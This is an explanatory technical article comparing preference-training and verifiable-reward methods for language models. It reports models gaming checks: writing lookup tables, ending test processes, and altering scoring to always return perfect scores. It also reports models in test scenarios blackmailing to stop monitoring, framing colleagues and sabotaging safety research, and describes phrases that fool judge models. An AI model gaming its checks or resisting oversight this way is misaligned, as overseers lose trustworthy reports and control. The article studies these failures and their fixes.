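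Training with a separate reward model often produces a better policy, and Swamy and colleagues propose that this is because the reward model makes the search easier. If good summaries follow from a fairly simple reward, this training first finds that reward and then needs to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

Experiments tested whether a separate reward model helps less when writing a summary should be no harder than judging one. On ordinary Reddit summaries, training with a separate reward model had an advantage of 10 to 12 percentage points over training without one, whether training used a small part of the comparisons or all of them. When summaries were limited to two words, which should make them no harder to write than to judge, the advantage shrank to about one point.

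It also disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that accounts for word order. To judge by this measure, a model needs access to the human summary, which it can then simply copy. Tripling the number of training examples by adding new prompts barely helped on the ordinary task, so a shortage of examples alone is a less likely explanation.

Both claims can be true. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why policies trained with DPO are sometimes worse. They reject it only as an explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate.

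The two explanations conflict on one piece of evidence. Swamy and colleagues count the better accuracy of separate reward models as support for their explanation, but in the Hamiltonian test writing was far harder than judging and the implicit reward was no worse. The ROUGE-L result doesn't decide between the explanations, because both predict that the advantage of separate reward models will disappear. ROUGE-L counts shared words, so relying on surface wording should do little harm.

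### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so training can also make the preferred response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They say it occurs when both the training loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses fall.

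Some displacement is harmless, because the probability may move to equally good answers. In the Reddit experiments, win rates rose when the probability of preferred summaries fell moderately, and worsened only when it fell further.

Razin and colleagues found that, even in very simple tests, training a model to prefer one answer can make that answer less likely and its opposite more likely. They trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

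The cause is how a language model represents words. Each token has a vector, and training on one comparison pushes other tokens up according to how well their vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for illustration, that the preferred token "No" is (2, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Its inner product with "Yes" is 3, so "Yes" gets a strong push upwards. Its inner product with "No" is −1, so this effect pushes "No" down, although training should favour it. The subtraction has removed most of what the two similar answers share, which here is their negative meaning.

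The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of cases both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

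Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change.

The remedy was to choose better comparisons. Razin and colleagues added up the hidden representations of each response, giving H⁺ for the preferred one and H⁻ for the rejected one, and calculated

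similarity = ⟨ H⁺, H⁻ ⟩ − ⟨ H⁺, H⁺ ⟩

A high value predicted displacement much better than the number of edits between the two texts did. Training with DPO on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted values made the models refuse more often. Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses also prevented refusals from falling, but increased them less.

Later safety training with different data led to the opposite problem, with models refusing more harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained several open models on a published set of safety comparisons. DPO and a safety-focused variant again made the preferred answers less likely, but the models resisted harmful requests better. They also gave worse answers in general. Increasing β did not reliably keep the models closer to the reference model.

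Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting their own method, and they tuned its settings but left the rival methods at their published defaults, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Their results still fit the view that the comparisons determine whether displaced probability goes to compliance, refusal or something else.

RLHF should be less prone to this failure, because the displacement comes from using the policy's probabilities as the reward, which DPO introduced. In RLHF, a separate reward model can learn from two similar refusals without changing the policy's probability of producing either. The policy then trains on its own responses, so if it begins to comply, the reward model scores those responses. The scores may still be wrong, however, and Razin and colleagues did not train an RLHF model on the same refusals for comparison.

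### Comparing and combining DPO with online training

Online methods train the policy on responses it generates during training. In the *Ultra-DPO* experiments, He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an online method without a value critic, against a separate reward model. Reward and win rate rose together throughout the range they tested, without the decline seen under DPO. At low KL, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL.

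Neither approach was consistently better. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO beat the starting model 84.3% of the time and GRPO did so 81.6% of the time. With a different training set and 805 general instructions as the test, GRPO led by 74.2% to 69.1%. These results are less favourable to separate reward models than Swamy and colleagues' results, so the advantage they found on summaries may not carry over to every task.

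He and colleagues also found a failure specific to the online methods. As KL grew, the trained policies' preferences eventually matched held-out human choices less than half the time, which suggests that the policies had gained part of their reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Online DPO, which uses the DPO loss but gets its labels from a reward model, behaved almost exactly like RLHF. The exploitation therefore seems to come from the separate reward model, which ordinary DPO doesn't have, rather than from reinforcement learning.

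The implicit reward can still be over-optimised. The method proposed by He and colleagues adds online training to DPO and uses the implicit reward to score new responses. With a moderate KL penalty on the online training, its win rate was 87.8%, the highest in the comparison. When they reduced that penalty almost to zero, KL rose sharply and the win rate fell. This is the most direct support for Gleave's hunch, because the policy was over-optimising a reward calculated from its own probabilities.

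Developers can also train a model with DPO first and then against a separate reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stricter first stage, with a higher β, led to more hacking damage in the second stage, although it might be expected to make that stage safer by starting it closer to the reference model. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then continued training against three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of hacking damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

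The evidence for this paradox is weak. Each of the three values of β had one reported run, and three random numbers have a one-in-six chance of coming out in increasing order. The KL penalty in the second stage also rose with β, so the runs differed in more than their DPO training. The damage measure counts only the periods when the reward has grown more than accuracy, relative to their starting values. For most of training the reward had grown less, and in the run with the lowest β the difference reached about minus three million, probably because a starting value close to zero was in the denominator.

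The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β concentrates the policy on fewer responses, which makes it easier to exploit. But their measure of spread was almost the same for all three policies, and the conclusion of their proof is that spread increases with β, contrary to the proposition it is meant to support. The earlier example with two equally likely summaries also contradicts their argument, since lowering β made the policy choose one summary almost every time. Strict DPO may still make later hacking worse, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it.

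Of the failures in these experiments, over-optimisation is the one that most clearly remains without a reward model. It has appeared with several model families, datasets and judges, and it persists because DPO still trains the model to fit a limited set of comparisons. Likelihood displacement is a new failure, at least in the form that turned refusals into compliance, and better comparisons can prevent it. Exploitation of a separate reward model disappears under ordinary DPO but returns once developers use such a model to label new responses.

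## Does replacing the reward model with a fixed check stop reward hacking?

DPO removes the reward model but keeps the human comparisons, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes both. In RLVR, the policy answers a question, a program checks the answer, and the result becomes the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for a coding problem, it runs the code on test cases.

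A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised stage and had the model write 16 answers to each question. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

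### Why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models

DeepSeek said it used rules in reasoning training because it had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The first version of DeepSeek's paper, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes, said that using a model to score individual reasoning steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

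R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, also had to handle writing and other open-ended requests, so DeepSeek brought reward models back for those. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another DeepSeek model, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers to prevent a bias towards length. Even so, the helpfulness reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage. The drop in programming performance is only indirect evidence of hacking, because training for helpfulness could weaken programming even with a perfect reward model.

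A reward model's score for unfamiliar text is partly a guess, like the reward for y₃, the response nobody had compared. Replacing the reward model with a rule removes this source of error, because the rule makes the same calculation however far the policy moves from the reference model. But a response can still pass the check without doing the task.

### A lookup table that passes

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The check runs the function on three fixed lists: [3, 1, 2], [5] and [−4, −9]. The policy can earn the full reward with a lookup table that returns 3 for the first list, 5 for the second and −4 for the third. A function that always returns the first number would also earn the full reward, because the largest number comes first in all three lists.

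Testing on random lists of three different numbers catches both programs. The lookup table fails almost every time. The function that returns the first number is right for a third of the lists, so it passes ten tests in a row only once in 59,049 attempts. But a program that ends the test process before any comparison runs may still pass, however many tests there are. To stop that, developers have to repair the software that runs the tests.

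Real models do write lookup tables. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the directions. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and such a list passes a check that only compares directions. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a list of the old names would then fail while a real rule would still work.

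Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, used this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models produced 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half. GPT-5 sometimes wrote something that looked like a rule but only listed particular cars.

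These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same RLVR pipeline and changed only the check. When the check compared only directions, a gap between the original score and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the check included the renaming. All the tasks involved trains, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

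### What a pass or fail reward reinforces

The formula for the best policy in RLHF also applies here, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. It multiplies the reference model's probability for every passing response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalization. Suppose the reference model writes a correct function 10% of the time, a lookup table that passes the check 1% of the time, and a failing program otherwise. If β is small, the best policy writes a correct function about 91% of the time and a lookup table about 9% of the time. The lookup table is now about nine times as common, but its share of the passing responses has not changed.

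In this ideal case, the policy's ratio of hacks to correct solutions comes from the reference model. Real training can change that ratio, because a policy that writes only lookup tables earns the same reward as one that writes only correct functions. Only the KL penalty preserves the original ratio. In R1-Zero's training, the penalty's coefficient β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so any drift towards hacking would have become part of the new reference.

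Researchers disagree about how much errors in the check matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR works despite faulty checks, even with up to 20% noise, and the hacking comes from the base model. In the other, RLVR amplifies hacking, and systematic errors in the check can delay, stall or ruin training.

Both accounts can be right if one concerns random errors and the other systematic ones, because a policy can learn to exploit only errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the check reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers. But if the check always accepts lookup tables, a lookup table earns 1, the same as a correct function, and may be easier to write, so the policy can learn to write lookup tables instead.

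Developers may not notice when a model hacks a fixed check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even the complete training record can be insufficient to tell whether answers are correct. The record contains only the check's verdicts, and a wrongly accepted answer has the same verdict as a correct one. The paper proposes auditing a sample of responses and using the results to correct the training. This reduced hacking and improved correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple one-step decision problems.

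### When a language model does the checking

Fixed rules also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. On a public benchmark of answer checking, a rule-based program for mathematics was right 67% of the time, while the best language models were right about 95% of the time. Developers therefore often use a language model to check whether an answer matches the reference answer, which puts a learned scorer back into the pipeline.

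Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered how badly this can fail when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL divergence surged. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's empty responses as correct.

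The team then tested ten such responses on other judges, using five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." None contained an answer, so accepting one was always a mistake.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
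| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on ordinary judging examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training that also included empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the fix that Zhao and colleagues proposed. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it as a wrong answer, and added the results to 160,000 ordinary judging examples. Most of the fall in the average came from the ordinary examples, which another team had published. The opening sentences mainly helped with the worst cases. The new judge agreed with human graders about as well as the judge without the extra examples, so it did not become too strict.

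Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped, mainly in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, the acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's response. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it raised the acceptance rate on the arithmetic problems from 13% to 88%.

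The repaired judge had not seen the ten test responses in training, so it had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But a policy in training can produce far more than ten responses. When the researchers searched for similar phrases, they quickly found new ones that fooled GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the arithmetic problems. A simple rule that compares final answers would have rejected all of these responses, so this failure came from using a language model as the judge.

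### From gaming tests to broader misbehaviour

Learning to game a test can make a policy misbehave in other ways too. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments that were vulnerable to cheating. The models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research, as Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs*. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow training signal to broad misbehaviour.

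The most reliable mitigation in the Anthropic study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated on the tests, but the cheating no longer led to broader misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the test cases wrong for 103 programming problems, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing a lookup table, and its instructions hinted at these hacks. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the hacking rate reached about 100% within 24 training steps.

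The researchers then tested the models for other misbehaviour. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour increased as the models began to hack, but not in runs where the models never learned to hack. When the researchers patched the environment's weaknesses, the models did not become more misaligned. Models given inoculation prompting had similarly low scores, even though they did hack. Their prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

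This suggests that the spread depends partly on what cheating means in context, since the hacks earned the same reward with and without the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried to change that meaning in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

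The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) looked at the cheating itself in two smaller Qwen models. With an inoculation prompt, the models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the prompt was removed. The method therefore limits what the model learns from cheating but leaves the check just as easy to game.

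Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards sabotaged oversight more often, but a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment.

### Test-gaming in the models of 2026

Developers are still finding this behaviour in their newest models. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of hacking the grader was high. In the same environments, 6% of episodes were actively exploitative. Awareness of a grader is not cheating in itself, and the rates in ordinary environments may be much lower.

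Anthropic's April card for the earlier Mythos Preview compared the model before and after post-training. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that card, states that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misaligned behaviour. In two cases the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores. Post-training includes much more than fixed checks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase those checks caused.

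OpenAI has published excerpts of reasoning in which a model speculates about how its answer will be scored, for example by whether it contains certain keywords. Such habits can also distort tests of the finished model. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that models may have had the chance to learn reward hacking strategies during training.

### Where a fixed check comes close to the goal

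The gap between check and goal is smallest in computer-checked proof. A proof checker verifies every logical step, so a proof that passes establishes the stated theorem. Developers can likewise require a proof that a program, such as the function here, returns the largest number for every possible list, instead of running three tests. No such proof exists for the lookup table or the function that returns the first number.

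The statement still has to express what people want. Suppose it requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A function that adds up the numbers, ignoring minus signs, satisfies this requirement but returns 6 for [3, 1, 2] instead of the maximum, 3. The developers also have to require that the result appear in the list. In this example, the mistake is in one short statement that people can read and correct.

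Most tasks cannot be checked this precisely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward can no longer be checked mechanically. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation for supervised training and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

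Between these extremes, stronger checks reduce hacking, as the renamed trains and the patched coding environment showed. Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or feeding a check many generated inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. The paper found that realistic bugs in checks for mathematics, code and software commands could all give incorrect answers high rewards.

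DeepSeek built some of its programming tests in a similar way. A language model wrote candidate tests, and the developers discarded those that correct programs failed and selected those that exposed flaws in incorrect programs. This makes the tests good at catching mistakes that have already appeared in submitted programs, but a policy in training may find new ones that the tests miss.

When a check cannot be exact, it is probably better to make it too strict than too lenient. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when checks erred towards accepting answers as when they erred towards rejecting them. The experiments used small models and one kind of task. A check that is too strict still withholds reward from some correct answers.

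Some developers instead add a learned reward model or a language model judge to catch answers that pass the rules but ignore the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this requires extra memory and computation during training. Adding the model also gives the policy a learned scorer to exploit again, although answers must still pass the fixed check.

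## What changes when the value critic is removed?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a value critic or a reward model. It used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead of PPO, the algorithm used to train the 2020 summariser.

The critic and the reward model both turn a text into a single number, but the reward model or fixed check scores the finished answer, while the critic only predicts that score from an incomplete answer. Removing the critic should therefore have more effect on how well the policy learns than on what goal it learns.

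### How the critic assigns credit

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question in three steps, and a fixed check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the start, the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 because the model gets this question right about a quarter of the time. The model sets up the equation correctly, and the prediction rises to 0.5. Then the model makes an arithmetic error, and the prediction falls to 0.05. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.

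PPO first calculates how much each step changed the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + V(after step t) − V(before step t)

Here V is the critic's prediction and rₜ is any reward that arrives at that step. The three values are +0.25, −0.45 and −0.05. PPO then adds up the changes from each step onwards to get the step's advantage, an estimate of how much better the step was than expected:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

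The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the correct set-up gets an advantage of +0.25 and the slip gets −0.45. These values are sensible but depend entirely on the critic's predictions. If λ is 1, the later predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the step. The set-up then gets −0.25 and the slip gets −0.5. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

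Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show why subtracting a prediction does not bias the policy's updates. The update for a token is the gradient of its log probability, multiplied by a weight. That gradient averages to zero over all the tokens the policy could have chosen, because their probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting a prediction from the weight therefore leaves the average update unchanged, however wrong the prediction is, as long as it does not depend on the chosen token. A good prediction makes individual updates less noisy.

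When λ is 1, a bad critic makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction. If λ is lower, the advantage also includes predictions made after the token, which depend on the token. The critic's mistakes therefore no longer cancel out, and they can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### How GRPO replaces the critic

GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and calculates the advantage of answer i from the group's rewards:

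Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. *SPPO* (2026) shows that if a fraction p of the group passes, each passing answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each failing one gets −√(p/(1−p)).

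In GRPO, the group mean replaces the critic's first prediction, since it estimates how hard the question is. But nothing replaces the predictions the critic makes partway through a response. In the three-step example, the correct set-up and the arithmetic slip would therefore both get an advantage of −0.58.

### Why wrong answers can grow longer

The original GRPO formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.00058. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

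*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The paper argues that the length division may have caused part of the growth.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and keeps only the subtraction of the mean. In the example, one advantage becomes 0.75 and the other three become −0.25, and a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter.

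This bias came from a line of code that divides by answer length, which developers can use with or without a critic. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although it is not in the PPO formula. Some had included it before GRPO existed.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different bias, because it increases the advantages most when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of eight answers split seven to one, the division raises the sum of the advantages, ignoring signs, from 1.75 to 5.3. For an even split, the sum rises from 4 to 8. The seven-to-one group therefore gains weight relative to the even split but still has less influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, uses the same seven-to-one example but overstates the effect when it describes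 the formula as loudest about questions that are almost decided.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. An extra percentage point then counts about five times as much on a question with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. GRPO still favours passing answers on every question, because 2 arcsin √p always rises with p, but the division changes how much the policy gives up on one question to improve on another.

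### What goes wrong with a badly trained critic

Without a value critic, the policy can't be misled by the critic's errors. This matters most for long answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that ordinary PPO failed in this setting. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores on AIME math problems fell. The fixed check scored only the final answer, so it did not reward the model for writing less.

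The researchers traced the collapse to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A critic that starts from it therefore predicts more reward with each added token. Early tokens get the largest advantages because more of these false increases come after them, and this bias towards early tokens makes the answers shorter. The 2020 summariser's critic started the same way, but its summaries were too short for the error to build up much.

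PPO's usual λ of 0.95 adds to the problem. The final reward's weight shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so a token 100 places earlier gets only about 0.6% of it. Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic by training it in advance on answers from a frozen policy and by setting λ to 1 for the critic but not for the policy. They then compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
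|---|---|
| PPO with the usual critic | 5.6% |
| PPO with a critic trained in advance, same λ for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| GRPO, no critic | 35.8% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% |

Removing the critic eliminated most of the failure, but repairing the critic worked slightly better. When answers were allowed to be longer, PPO with the repaired critic scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, which has no critic. The two scored about the same on science questions and programming. Most of the training data was mathematical.

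Other teams have reached different conclusions about which method is better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes one project that found PPO stable and another in which PPO clearly beat GRPO, while several others had good results with GRPO. Both successful PPO projects set λ to 1, which fits Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that a critic can also change the goal of training. Developers often discard answers that hit the length limit, because their rewards are noisy. If the critic isn't trained on these answers, it learns to predict the reward of completed answers only. Zhou and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the policy then maximises its average reward on the answers it completes.

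Suppose a policy completes half its answers, with an average reward of 0.6 for those and zero for the rest. Its overall average is 0.3. If it completes only 10% of its answers but earns 0.9 for each, the overall average falls to 0.09, even though the average for completed answers has risen. Something similar happened when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems. The reward for completed answers rose until nearly every answer hit the 32,768-token limit.

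They fixed this by showing the critic all the answers and withholding the unfinished ones only from the policy's updates. They also gave less weight to questions with noisy rewards when training the critic and used smaller batches. Training collapsed in two of three runs with only the first fix, and in none of the three runs with all the changes. The study did not compare the method with GRPO, so it cannot show that a stable critic is better than none. The method also samples 16 or 32 answers to each question to estimate the noise, so it needs both a critic and the extra answers that GRPO uses instead of one.

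### A case where removing the critic helped

When a goal is subjective, a critic may have little reliable signal to learn from. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce less social bias, using a small reward model to score its answers. The critic in the PPO run learned little, and its prediction error fell by only about 15% over training.

GRPO with four answers per prompt did better than PPO on every benchmark. The table below also includes results for other group sizes. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure toxic language, BBQ tests whether a model avoids stereotypes when a question gives too little information, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

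| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 2 answers | GRPO, 4 answers | GRPO, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| BBQ (higher is better) | 27.5% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 38.4% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 39.4% | 41.4% |

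With two answers per prompt, GRPO beat PPO on the toxicity tests but lost on the other two. Removing the critic alone therefore did not produce the full gain, which depended on comparing more answers. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence for group comparison, and it probably is, but the larger groups also gave the policy several times as many scored answers to learn from. On a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, every method made BBQ results worse, but GRPO was again the best method on the other benchmarks.

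Some of the sample answers are also odd. Given a prompt about a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO model generated a reply about having a friend who used to be in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues count this as successfully avoiding a harmful premise. But a reward for low bias does not depend on relevance, so an irrelevant answer can score well. TruthfulQA results did not fall, but multiple-choice questions cannot detect irrelevant replies.

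### What the policy loses without a critic

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. With four answers per group, a policy that gets a question right 25% of the time fails all four in about 32% of groups. At a pass rate of 5%, all four fail in 81% of groups, and even with 16 answers per group, all fail in 44%. The policy therefore learns less often from hard questions, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

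A critic can still provide a signal when every answer in a group fails, because it also learns from earlier answers. If it predicts a reward of 0.05 and the answer fails, the policy gets a small negative signal. *NGRPO* (2025) restores a signal to failed groups by adding an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward. If that answer counts towards the mean and standard deviation, each answer in a group of four failures gets a signal of −0.5.

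*Ring-Zero* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants, DAPO and CISPO, in reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. The variants strengthen the learning signal from improbable tokens. Both more quickly reduced the share of groups in which every answer failed, but their training was less stable than GRPO's. CISPO was the fastest and least stable of the three.

The group mean is also a noisy estimate of the pass rate. If the true rate is 25%, the mean of four answers is typically off by about 22 percentage points. Larger groups reduce the noise, but generating the extra answers uses part of the compute saved by dropping the critic.

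Outside language models, removing the critic can severely hurt performance. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler critic-free methods on five standard control tasks, with ten runs for each method. PPO, which uses a critic, clearly did better on four of the tasks, including making simulated bodies run and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The exception was CartPole, a short task in which a cart balances a pole. PPO often reached the maximum score on it but then got worse, possibly because the researchers had not tuned it.

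The gap was widest on HalfCheetah, where each attempt lasts a fixed time even if the simulated two-legged runner moves badly. None of the critic-free methods learned this task when they gave equal weight to all future rewards. In the other tasks, an attempt can end early, which separates good attempts from bad ones and makes a single score for the whole attempt more informative.

These results probably exaggerate what language models lose without a critic. Answers to the same prompt have the same starting point, but de Oliveira and colleagues grouped simulations that started differently, so some of the differences in reward had nothing to do with the policy. They also point out that language models begin with strong pretrained abilities and usually get one reward at a clear end. Language models still lose detailed credit, and longer tasks should make this worse. Developers can restore some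 of that detail by rewarding individual reasoning steps.

### A flawed reward stays flawed

Neither a critic nor a group mean provides a check on whether the reward is right. Suppose a coding check accepts lookup tables, and a group of four programs contains one correct function, one lookup table and two failures. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives both the correct function and the lookup table an advantage of +1. A critic trained on the same rewards would learn to predict a high reward as soon as a program started to look like a lookup table. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, PPO and GRPO both optimise the reward they are given.

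*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a clear alignment failure in training without a critic. A model was trained with GRPO against a faulty check for only 320 responses. The check accepted 69.5% of the model's test answers before training and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. A second starting model ended with 0.5% of its answers correct and 98.8% accepted.

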